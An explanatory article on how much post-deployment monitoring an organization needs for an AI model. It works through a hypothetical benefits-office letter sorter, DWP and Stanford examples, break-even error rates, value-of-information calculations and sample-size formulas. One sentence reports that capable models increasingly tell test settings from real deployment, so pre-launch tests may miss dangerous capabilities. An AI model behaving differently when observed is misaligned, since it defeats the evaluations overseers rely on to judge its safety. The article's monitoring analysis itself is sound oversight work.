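# How much monitoring information an organization needs about a deployed model's performance

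## What is monitoring of a deployed model, and why is the right amount unsettled?

Monitoring a deployed model means measuring an AI system after an organization has started using it. Examples include a clerk rereading fifty of last week's outputs, a dashboard that counts failed requests, a survey of users, and a program that compares this month's inputs with last year's. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines the term very broadly, as any type of measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

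Software teams monitored their programs for crashes and delays long before current AI systems existed, but this is not enough for a model that has learned its behavior from data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes "silent failures," in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. No error message appears, so someone has to check the quality of the responses.

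The organization that has to monitor a model often did not build it. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, or a product containing it. The adopting organization uses the model in its own work and is responsible for the results, whether or not it built the model.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 letters a month. A vendor's model sorts them into urgent and not urgent, and clerks handle the urgent ones first. In a test before launch, the model sorted 2% of letters wrongly. If that rate held in use, the model would missort about 200 letters a month, and nobody would know which ones. The office must decide how much it needs to monitor the model after launch before it can reasonably rely on the sorting.

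### Why a test before launch does not settle the matter

The 2% describes how the model handled the office's test letters on that day, and real letters may differ. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool much like the invented one. It reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, for example because of a risk of suicide or domestic abuse. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record of November 2025, the team tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and it handled them all without failure. After launch, staff reviewed its outputs by hand every day and kept adjusting its thresholds. This improved its precision (the share of flagged letters that deserved the flag), which shows that the test had missed some errors.

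A medical study found a much larger gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots). On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the UK public to consult one of the models or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without one. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Testing the models with exam-style questions or simulated patients did not predict the shortfall.

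The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and the percentages probably do not apply to current ones. The cause depends less on the generation of model, since the researchers had supplied complete and tidy descriptions and the public did not. A letter sorter does not hold conversations, but people who write to a benefits office also leave things out or put the important fact on page three.

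Outputs can also vary when the input stays the same. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but hardware effects can still change the result. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. Most of the wording stayed the same, so a distinct output may still give the same answer.

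For a model that sorts letters, what matters is whether the verdict changes between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), variation between runs was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds for a sorter, it will give clear letters the same verdict every time but may not do so for borderline ones. The overall success rate can stay steady even when individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers ran GPT-5 three times on one task. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, although the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. An office that reruns one disputed letter therefore learns little about how well the model sorts letters in general.

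*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, cites earlier findings of larger shifts, in which accuracy changed by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings. The paper does not claim that its own runs are exactly reproducible, because it used hosted models without control over the hardware or the batching (the grouping of requests for processing). An office that uses a vendor's hosted model is in the same position. A shift of a few points would be large compared with an error rate of 2%, though accuracy should shift less on a task with few borderline cases.

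After deployment, both the model and the conditions it works in can change. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers. (In the title of the paper on gpt-4o-mini, the word instead means variation between runs.) A new claim form that prompts a new kind of letter changes the inputs. A new rule that shortens the deadline for appeals changes the correct answers, so the same letter could wait in March but be urgent in April. The vendor may also replace the model with a newer version. Participants in the workshops reported by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to adapt to vendors' rapid releases.

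For the most capable general-purpose systems, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real deployment, so testing before launch could miss dangerous capabilities. This is a greater concern for a system that takes actions on its own inside an organization's accounts than for a letter sorter, where it is a minor concern.

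### Who can see what

Monitoring after launch draws on several kinds of information, and no single party holds them all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how customers integrate and use a model, data on how people use the applications built on it, and data on impacts and incidents.

The vendor knows which version of the model is running and, if it hosts the model, can watch traffic and failures across many customers. It usually does not know whether an output was right for the customer's purpose. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 edition of an index of AI developers' transparency, likewise write that a developer does not know how its model is being used unless the organization deploying it monitors that use and passes the information on.

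The adopting organization has the other half of the information. The benefits office has the letter, the model's verdict and clerks who can tell whether the letter was urgent, so it is the best placed of all the parties to establish an error rate for its own letters. But it cannot look inside the model, and it may not learn that the vendor has changed it. How much a vendor will disclose is a separate difficulty. The organization also cannot see all of its own staff's AI use, because employees sometimes put work questions to AI services through personal accounts.

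Users see only individual cases. A clerk might notice that the model sorted a letter oddly. The person who wrote the letter notices only that the reply came late, and may not know that a model sorted it. Either may stay silent if complaining takes effort, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the model is working well.

Outside auditors can compare several organizations and have less reason to overstate a model's performance, but they see only what the vendor and the adopting organization let them see, usually for a short time. One workshop participant said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

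In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns the monitoring of drift and system stability to a product's developers, and the monitoring of clinical workflow safety to the organizations that adopt it. This rough division of labor is sensible, but a developer's average over hundreds of hospitals can hide drift that matters to one of them. The paper also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organizations.

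### The four parts of monitoring depth

Monitoring depth is how much an organization knows about its system in use: what it observes, how many cases it checks, how often it checks, and how much it records about each case. An organization can have a lot of one and almost none of another. For example, a dashboard that logs the response time for all 10,000 letters covers every case but doesn't show whether the model sorted any of them correctly.

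The office most wants to observe the error rate, the share of tasks of a stated kind that the model gets wrong. The kind matters because error rates can differ greatly between kinds, as another DWP tool shows. It flags messages from claimants of Universal Credit, a UK benefit, that may indicate a risk of harm, and it handles about 2 million messages a month. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a record of October 2025, reports development data with 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 others. On those data, a model that never raised a flag would be wrong on about 1% of all messages but 100% of urgent ones. In 2024 the real tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages (its recall), so it missed about one in five. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were urgent, was 15.3%, which DWP expects for so rare an outcome. Staff still answer every message in the ordinary way, which limits the harm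 of a miss.

DWP watches that tool's accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain it if either becomes "unacceptable". The record gives no threshold for this. Neither measure would readily show a rise in missed urgent messages, because urgent messages are so few that missing more of them barely changes accuracy, and precision covers only the messages the tool flagged.

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct answers. A checked case is a task whose result has been compared, usually by a person, with the correct answer. Because checking takes time, organizations often use a proxy instead, a quantity that is easy to observe and stands in for correctness. The number of complaints is one proxy. The number of letters that clerks move from one pile to the other is a better one, provided the clerks open the letters in both piles.

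The more letters the office checks, the more precisely it knows the error rate. Suppose clerks check 500 letters picked at random from one month and find 10 in the wrong pile. The observed error rate is 2%, but another 500 letters from the same month might easily have contained 6 errors or 14. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 10 errors in 500, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1% to a little under 4%, or from roughly 100 to almost 400 wrongly sorted letters a month. If the office took many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

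How often to check is a separate choice. The same 500 checks spread over a year come to about 42 a month. The office would then know less about any single month, but it might notice a decline before the year ended.

The last part is detail. A clerk can record only "right" or "wrong", or can also keep the scanned text, the model version and the reason for the correction. The verdicts alone are enough to compute an error rate, but not to find out why errors rose in May or whether all the new ones came from handwritten letters. Since the same clerks do the checking and the recording, more of one part usually means less of another.

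### What practitioners have left open

NIST AI 800-4 is the most direct attempt so far to collect what practitioners know and do not know about these choices. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the literature by theme.

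Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended, which for the benefits office means whether it sorts correctly. Operational monitoring covers infrastructure problems such as outages and delays. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system work together, and would detect that clerks had stopped opening the "not urgent" pile. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and standards. Monitoring of large-scale impacts covers wide downstream effects on people. Most of what an office needs to judge its sorter falls under functionality, where the researchers observe that practitioners worry more about how to measure than about what to measure.

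On scope, participants asked whether monitoring should follow the level of risk or the particular use, and when an AI feature inside a commercial product is so marginal a change that it needs no monitoring. On cadence, they asked how often to monitor, whether the calendar or events should trigger a check, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question of when an organization may stop re-evaluating came from the literature. Rao and colleagues record these questions but do not answer them, because their purpose was to document the difficulties. The question of cadence is among the few that NIST chose to highlight in *New Report*, its announcement of March 9, 2026.

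The workshops are good evidence that experienced people find the matter unclear, but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is, because NIST chose the guests for two of the three and worked from notes, without recordings. The literature review also stopped in June 2025. The later review by Naveed and colleagues found much the same gaps. It sorts monitoring frequency into scheduled, real-time and a mixture of the two, but doesn't say whether scheduled checks should be days or months apart, and it lists what share of traffic to sample as an open problem. Little evidence exists to settle these questions. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

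Better studies could fill part of this gap, for example by measuring how quickly a given scheme of checks catches a given kind of decline. They could not produce one correct amount of monitoring for everybody, because the amount also depends on what an organization does with the model's output. The benefits office can manage with fairly little checking if clerks read every letter within two days anyway and the model only sets the order. With the same model, letters and 2%, it needs a good deal more if nobody opens the "not urgent" pile for a month.

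## What makes monitoring information sufficient for a decision?

An organization monitors a model to decide what to do with it. It can keep the model as it is, restrict it to the cases it handles well, repair it, or withdraw it and go back to what it used before. The organization has sufficient information once it can choose among these options and further checking is unlikely to improve the choice enough to justify the effort.

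By this standard, an organization can collect a lot of data and still not have enough information to make a decision. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial in which Afshar and colleagues monitored AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. The trial covered 20 providers and 8,527 encounters. It measured documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether the notes were good enough to keep.

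An accuracy metric can also be the wrong one for the decision. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital. The model passed the usual threshold on its main metric, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The oversight committee then asked how often the high-risk flags were correct, and found that most were wrong. Care teams soon learn to ignore such alerts, so the share of correct flags mattered more to the decision than the main metric did.

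Different choices also require different information. Whether to keep or withdraw the benefits office's letter sorter depends mostly on its overall error rate. The office must know the error rate for each kind of letter to restrict the sorter's use, and someone must find out why the sorter fails before it can be repaired.

An organization also has to prepare for withdrawing a model. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a system that starts to fail or loses technical support because its vendor has gone out of business. If nobody can monitor a system that keeps learning in use, the paper suggests a short license, after which the system has to pass validation again.

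### Stanford Health Care's framework

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, has built its monitoring around such decisions. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that obliges staff to take specific actions when a system does not behave as intended. It has three kinds of monitoring:

- System integrity monitoring looks for outages, errors while the system runs, and unintended effects of changes in the surrounding IT systems.
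- Performance monitoring looks at whether the system stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore the input data, change.
- Impact monitoring looks at whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

Each system's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act when a metric changes and what they should do. The organization uses the results when deciding which systems to update, modify or decommission. For the letter sorter, the three kinds would cover failed scans, wrongly sorted letters, and whether urgent letters get faster replies, since even a sorter that made no errors would have no impact if clerks ignored its piles.

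*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports what this monitoring found in ChatEHR, Stanford's system for running language models on patient records. ChatEHR has a chat interface and seven automations, which are fixed prompts that run on defined sets of patients. One automation looks for patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care, and another looks for surgical patients who may also need care from a hospital physician. Clinicians agreed with the suggestion in 81% of their feedback on the first and 77.9% of their feedback on the second. They then referred 20% of the confirmed hospice candidates to inpatient hospice, while hospital physicians saw 50% of the confirmed surgical candidates. There may be good reasons for the low referral rate, but a hospital that measured only agreement would not know to ask about them.

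Like precision, these agreement figures do not measure how many suitable patients the model missed. Stanford made the opposite choice in its automation for infections after surgery, which it designed to catch nearly all of them while accepting many wrong flags. Its target is for trained reviewers to confirm an infection in 10% of the cases they review, a rate that would be poor for the hospice screen. The infection automation has still reduced chart review by 40%, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page last modified in August 2026.

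Some of these findings led to decisions. In a 2024 pilot, only one-eighth of the shift summaries a model drafted for nurses were usable, and the team concluded that the prompts and context needed significant work. In July 2025, researchers examined 447 summaries from the pilot of the chat interface and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Stanford's executives saw the pilot's findings in August and approved a rollout to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners. After the launch, a 10% sample of conversations contained 719 summaries, which averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. Shah and colleagues do not report an error rate at which the executives would have rejected the rollout.

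OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's second-hand summary of the framework, describes two other decisions. It reports that Stanford expanded the hospice screen after reviewing all three kinds of metrics. It also reports that a tool for detecting peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) fell short on process measures, and that Stanford changed the workflow around it. If this is right, impact monitoring led to a fix that did not change the model.

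Stanford's monitoring has gaps. Stanford has no performance figure for an automation that screens patients for transfer to a less intensive unit, because it introduced the automation before it began consistently collecting clinicians' feedback. It credits the automation with at least $2.4 million a year in added revenue. Only about 5% of users give feedback in the chat interface. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are difficult for health systems with fewer resources, and that departments in a complex organization can disagree about what counts as success.

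### The break-even error rate

A plan that ties actions to metrics needs a number at which to act. Suppose that sorting a letter costs the benefits office $0.50 with the model and $3 with staff, that staff sort 1% of letters wrongly, and that each wrongly sorted letter costs $50 in rework and late payments, whoever sorted it. If the model's error rate is e, then the expected cost per letter is:

- with the model: $0.50 + $50 × e
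- with staff: $3 + $50 × 0.01 = $3.50

The two are equal when $50 × e is $3, which gives e = 6%. This is the break-even error rate, the error rate above which the organization would do better with its alternative to the model. In general:

break-even error rate = alternative's error rate + (alternative's cost per task − model's cost per task) ÷ cost of an error

At the 2% rate measured in the launch test, a letter costs $1.50 with the model, and the office saves $20,000 a month on its 10,000 letters compared with using staff. At 10%, a letter costs $5.50 and the office loses $20,000 a month. To decide whether to keep or withdraw the model, the office needs to know whether the true rate is above or below the break-even rate of 6%. Whether it is 2% or 3% hardly matters for that decision, so the office can usually check far fewer cases than it would need for an exact figure.

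The break-even rate can change even if the model stays the same. If the office has dismissed its sorting staff and would have to pay an agency $6 a letter for the same quality of work, the rate rises to 12%. The office would then keep the model even at a 10% error rate.

Restricting the model's use can also be worthwhile when its overall error rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 of the month's letters are handwritten and the model gets 11% of them wrong, against 1% of the 9,000 typed ones. The total is 110 errors plus 90, or 2% overall, which is well below break-even. But a handwritten letter costs $6 with the model and $3.50 with staff, so the office would save $2,500 a month by giving the handwritten letters to staff.

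Repairing a model is worth more than withdrawing it when the repair works and is cheap. If the error rate has risen to 10%, withdrawing the model saves $20,000 a month, whereas a repair that brings the rate back to 2% saves $40,000, minus the cost of the repair. So the office has a reason to keep enough detail to find the cause of the increase.

The same arithmetic roughly applies to Stanford's chat interface. Shah and colleagues estimate its potential value at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. That is $20 a query, against $0.16 for running the model, and they subtract nothing for errors. If a summary saves the same ten minutes and contains 2.33 unsupported claims, the gain disappears once the average claim costs more than about $8.50 to catch or tolerate. Many such claims are probably harmless, but a wrong lab value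 that reaches a treatment decision could cost thousands of times as much. A count of the serious unsupported claims would therefore be more useful for this decision than Stanford's count of all unsupported claims per summary.

### The value of information

The office can use the break-even rate to decide when to act, but not how much to spend on finding out whether the actual rate is above or below it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the data instead of before. It depends on what the organization already believes, how the data could change its decision, and how large the loss from a wrong choice would be.

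Say the office must decide who will sort next month's 10,000 letters and can check some of this month's first. From the launch test and its experience since, it believes there is a 90% chance that the model's error rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The month would then cost:

| Choice | If the rate is 2% | If the rate is 10% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | $15,000 | $55,000 | $19,000 |
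| Use staff | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |

Without further information, the office should keep the model, at an expected cost of $19,000. If it knew the true rate, it would keep the model at 2% and use staff at 10%, for an expected cost of 0.9 × $15,000 + 0.1 × $35,000 = $17,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $2,000. Checking letters can't be worth more than that for this decision, so at $5 a check the office should never check more than 400.

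A sample gives imperfect information. Switching to staff saves $20,000 if the error rate is 10% and wastes $20,000 if it is 2%, so the office should switch only if it thinks the 10% rate is more likely. Checking a single letter costs $5 and cannot justify switching. An error is five times as likely at 10% as at 2%, so finding one raises the chance that the model has the higher rate from 10% to about 36%, and the office would still keep the model.

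With 50 checks, three errors put the chance of a bad model at about 20% and four put it at about 58%, so the office should switch at four. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 50 contains four or more errors 75.0% of the time. If it is 2%, this happens 1.8% of the time. The expected saving from catching a bad model is 0.1 × 0.750 × $20,000, or about $1,500. The expected loss from withdrawing a good one is 0.9 × 0.018 × $20,000, or about $320. The difference, about $1,180, is the value of the sample, and after $250 for the checks the office is about $930 better off. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

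| Checked cases | Use staff at | Chance of catching a 10% model | Chance of wrongly withdrawing a 2% model | Value of the sample | Cost of checking | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 errors | 26% | 1.6% | $240 | $50 | $190 |
| 50 | 4 errors | 75% | 1.8% | $1,180 | $250 | $930 |
| 100 | 7 errors | 88% | 0.4% | $1,690 | $500 | $1,190 |
| 200 | 12 errors | 98% | 0.1% | $1,950 | $1,000 | $950 |

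The net return peaks at about $1,200, near 105 checks. Anything from 85 to 125 checks comes within about $40 of that, so the office does not need to find the exact number. Additional checks beyond the peak still reduce the office's uncertainty, but they cost more than they return.

How long the decision will stand matters more than adding or dropping a few checks. If it will stand for a year and the error rate will stay the same, perfect information is worth $24,000, and 200 checks return about $2,600 more than 100. An office that can reconsider every month needs less information for each decision. If the office's only alternative is the agency at $6 a letter, information is worth nothing for choosing between the two, because the office would keep the model at either error rate. Checks could then be worth their cost only by helping the office repair or restrict the model.

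### Sample sizes for clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians use this method to judge how large a validation study should be. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, applied the value of perfect information to models that predict a patient's risk. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) extended it to testing such a model in a new population. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, calculated the value of a study of a given size.

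They measure value as net benefit, which is the number of patients a model correctly selects for treatment minus the number it selects wrongly, weighted by the risk at which doctors choose to treat. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 2% or more accepts 49 needless treatments for each patient who needed one. The same weighting can be used for other errors that differ in cost, such as missing an urgent letter and wrongly marking a letter as urgent. A single figure of $50 per error works only while the mix of the two errors stays about the same.

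Their case study used a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 17,796 patients from outside the United States. The current information about its performance came from a random sample of 500 US patients, 43 of whom had died. The options were to use the model, treat everybody or treat nobody. At a treatment threshold of 2%, perfect information was worth 0.00125 correctly selected patients per decision, net of wrong selections. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that comes to 1,004 patients. A further study of 1,000 patients would capture 806 of these, and enlarging the study beyond 4,000 would add very little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, perfect information was worth nothing, because the first 500 patients were already enough to choose between the options.

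The study's value depends heavily on who is deciding. The figure of 806 patients is for a national panel whose guideline covers every heart attack in the country. For a single hospital with 400 heart attack patients a year, the same study would be worth about 0.4 of a patient a year, and the hospital would be right not to pay for it alone.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues choose not to propose a rule for the best sample size. They measure benefits in patients and study costs in money, and converting one into the other takes assumptions they prefer to leave to a later analysis. They also consider only uncertainty from a finite sample, not whether the sample represents the patients on whom doctors will use the model. The office's calculation is easier because the office has put a dollar figure on an error, but the result depends on how accurate that figure is.

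### Three other rules

Most organizations do not calculate the value of information. They may instead set monitoring depth by risk tier, require a fixed statistical guarantee, or ask for a structured argument that the system is acceptable. Evidence from practice is scarce. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* cites a review of 35 governance frameworks for clinical AI and notes that such work lacks operational data from deployed governance efforts.

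**Risk tiers** suit an organization with many tools and few analysts. IHI recommends much more rigorous monitoring for a model that influences the treatment of acutely ill patients than for one that helps schedule appointments, a distinction that doesn't require estimating a probability. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring language models by capability (such as summarizing) and separately monitoring only those applications above some threshold of risk, which it describes as a likely minority. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, likewise wants surveillance of medical devices to focus on those whose outputs are unpredictable and could meaningfully harm patients.

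However, ranking tools by tier does not establish how many checked cases are enough for any of them. A tier also reflects how bad a failure would be, not how much a check could change a decision. A dangerous model that staff have already tested on thousands of cases may need fewer new checks than a moderately risky one that nobody has looked at since launch. Each tier could come with default numbers that the organization adjusts as evidence accumulates. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) suggests something similar, with less frequent review for systems that have proved stable and closer surveillance for those near a safety threshold. But somebody still has to choose the defaults, and choosing them well requires weighing the harm errors cause against the resources checks require. Tiers seem most useful for deciding which tools deserve that work first. Some laws also use tiers, for other reasons.

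**A fixed statistical guarantee** might require 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6%. Its advantage is that an outsider can verify it without knowing or trusting the organization's beliefs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for statistical tests partly because they reduce reliance on subjective assessments. *Beyond P-Values* proposes that regulators require continuing proof that several quantities stay within bounds. One of these is cumulative regret, the total loss from making choices worse than the best one available.

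Sadatsafavi and colleagues object that arbitrary significance levels do not necessarily lead to better decisions. The benefits office shows how the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose it checks 100 letters and finds four errors. A model with a true error rate of 6% would do that well or better about 28% of the time, so the office is far from 95% confidence and cannot meet the guarantee. Yet based on the office's own beliefs, the chance that the model is bad has fallen from 10% to about 2%. If the office used staff until it could meet the guarantee, it would probably give up $20,000 a month.

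A good argument for the guarantee is that the office reached its 2% only because it assumed the error rate had to be either 2% or 10%. A model with a 4% error rate would also produce four errors in 100 on average, and four would not be unusual at 6% or 7%. The guarantee requires more data because it allows for all of these rates. It makes sense where the organization has a motive to be optimistic, or where the people who bear the harm have no say in the calculation. But for the office's own choice between the model and its staff, 95% is a convention unrelated to the $5, the $50 or the $20,000.

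**A structured assurance case**, long used in safety engineering, is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the letter sorter, the main claim could be that the model sorts fewer than 6% of this month's letters wrongly. The smaller claims would be that the checked letters were a random selection, that the clerks who checked them were right, and that the vendor did not change the model during the month. The table of sample sizes does not cover any of these smaller claims, and its numbers may be useless if one is false. An assurance case is most useful when such doubts outweigh the uncertainty from sampling, or when failures are too rare or too varied to count.

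An organization has to explain why a piece of data supports a claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks when operational data can support claims about a system's quality, since deployed systems produce such data just by running.

An assurance case has no natural stopping point, and the people who write it, who usually want the system approved, can always add more reassuring evidence. An independent reviewer who looks for ways each claim could be false reduces this danger but cannot remove it, and the reviewer's time also costs money. An assurance case can, however, include a value-of-information calculation. The calculation determines how many letters to check, and the rest of the argument gives reasons to believe the results.

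### Problems with the value-of-information rule

The calculation depends on a prior, which is what the organization believed before it saw the data, and the prior may be a guess. The example assumes a 10% chance that the model is bad but doesn't prove it. If the chance is really 1%, perfect information is worth only $200, and the office should not pay $500 for 100 checks. An office that wants to save money on monitoring can therefore justify doing so by claiming that the model is unlikely to be bad.

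The office can guard against this by repeating the calculation with other priors. With a 5% chance of a bad model, 100 checks return about $310 net, and with a 20% chance they return about $3,020. So 100 checks are worthwhile anywhere in that range, and the office does not have to choose an exact prior within it. To go as low as 1%, it would need a better reason than a vendor's assurance, such as a large and recent set of checked cases.

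Assuming only two possible error rates was also a simplification. At a true rate of 7%, the model would cost the office $5,000 a month more than staff, and a sample of 100 would miss the problem a little under half the time. A rate close to break-even is hard to detect, but it also costs the office less. A realistic prior would cover many rates, which would complicate the arithmetic but not change the method.

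A more serious objection is that the $50 covers only the office's own cost. If the model puts a letter about an eviction in the wrong pile, the person who wrote it may lose a home, while the office loses only an hour to rework. If the average error costs $200 once the harm to letter writers is included, the break-even error rate falls from 6% to 2.25%. With the same 90% and 10% probabilities, the expected cost of keeping the model for a month becomes $61,000, against $50,000 for staff, so the office should now withdraw the model unless checks show that it is good. The value of perfect information rises from $2,000 to $4,500. If the average error costs more than $250, the model is worse than staff even at a 2% error rate.

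The method allows an organization to take outsiders into account but does not require it to. Some harms are also hard to price. An office could reasonably refuse to weigh a missed suicide threat against postage and wages, and decide to always send certain letters to a person, whatever the calculation shows for the rest. It would then use the value of information only to choose among options that follow this rule.

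Monitoring information can also be useful outside the organization that collects it. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice a problem has no obvious way to share what it learned. If forty benefits offices use the same sorter, a fault that one of them discovers could save all forty money, but the office that pays for the checks counts only its own saving, so each office will check less than the group would want. Paragon Health Institute proposes registries that would combine performance data from many health systems, which is one way to make up this shortfall.

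## How many checked cases establish how often the model fails?

If the office doesn't assume that the sorter's error rate is either 2% or 10%, it has to estimate the rate from checked letters. A few hundred checks give a useful estimate of the overall error rate, but showing that a grave error is very rare can take more letters than the office receives in two months.

### Estimating the error rate

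Suppose that clerks pick n letters at random, and that the model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly k errors = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of n. The observed error rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and in about 95% of large samples it is within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. To estimate the rate within a margin d, the office therefore needs

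n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 753 letters, roughly seven times as many checks as were worth making to choose between the model and staff. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number to 3,012. The office also has to guess p before it starts, and if the true rate is 4%, a one-point margin takes 1,476 letters. If the office only wants to know the error rate for the 10,000 letters from one month, about 700 checks are enough instead of 753, because the sample is then a noticeable share of them.

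*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) uses the same formula and calculates that about 246 test cases will measure an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points. That margin would be too wide to be useful for an error rate of 2%. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) measured accuracy on repeated random subsets of 50 to 500 test examples, and the results varied much less between the larger subsets. In theory, the standard deviation should fall by a factor of about three from 50 to 500 examples.

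The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when a sample contains few errors. If clerks check 50 letters and find one error, the approximation gives a 95% interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper end would wrongly reassure the office that the model is below its break-even rate of 6%. The Wilson interval is a better choice. For x errors in n letters, it is

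(x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x) ÷ n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For one error in 50 checked cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%, so the office cannot yet rule out an error rate above break-even. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which 95% intervals from the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals did better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in small samples, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated confidence level. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported performance metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

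### The rule of three

Often the office only needs to show that the error rate is below some limit. If the rate is p, the chance that n random letters contain no error is (1 − p)^n. A flawless sample rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which it would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the break-even rate of 6%, it gives 50 letters, and the exact formula gives 49.

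At $5 a check, 49 letters cost only $245, but a good model will often fail the test. A model with an error rate of 2% gets through 49 letters without an error only 37% of the time. The office can allow for a few errors if it checks more letters:

| Errors allowed | Letters to check | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 37% |
| 1 | 78 | 54% |
| 2 | 103 | 66% |

The organization has to choose the row before it starts checking letters. If clerks keep adding letters until the model passes, a bad model will pass more than 5% of the time.

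Rare errors are much more expensive to rule out. Suppose the office wants to be confident that the model puts a letter about suicide or an eviction in the "not urgent" pile less than once in 10,000 letters, or about once a month. It would have to check 29,956 letters, about three months of mail, and find no such error. The checks would cost about $150,000, while the model saves $60,000 over the same period. If the clerks found one such error, they would have to check about 47,400 letters in total.

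### What raises the number

Measuring the error rate for a **small group** takes many more random draws. Suppose that people writing in a second language send 5% of the mail, and the office wants to know the error rate for their letters to within one percentage point. If that rate is also about 2%, the office needs to check 753 of their letters, which would take about 15,060 random draws from all the mail. Picking letters only from this group reduces the number of checks to 753, but it doesn't shorten the wait, because the group sends only 500 letters a month.

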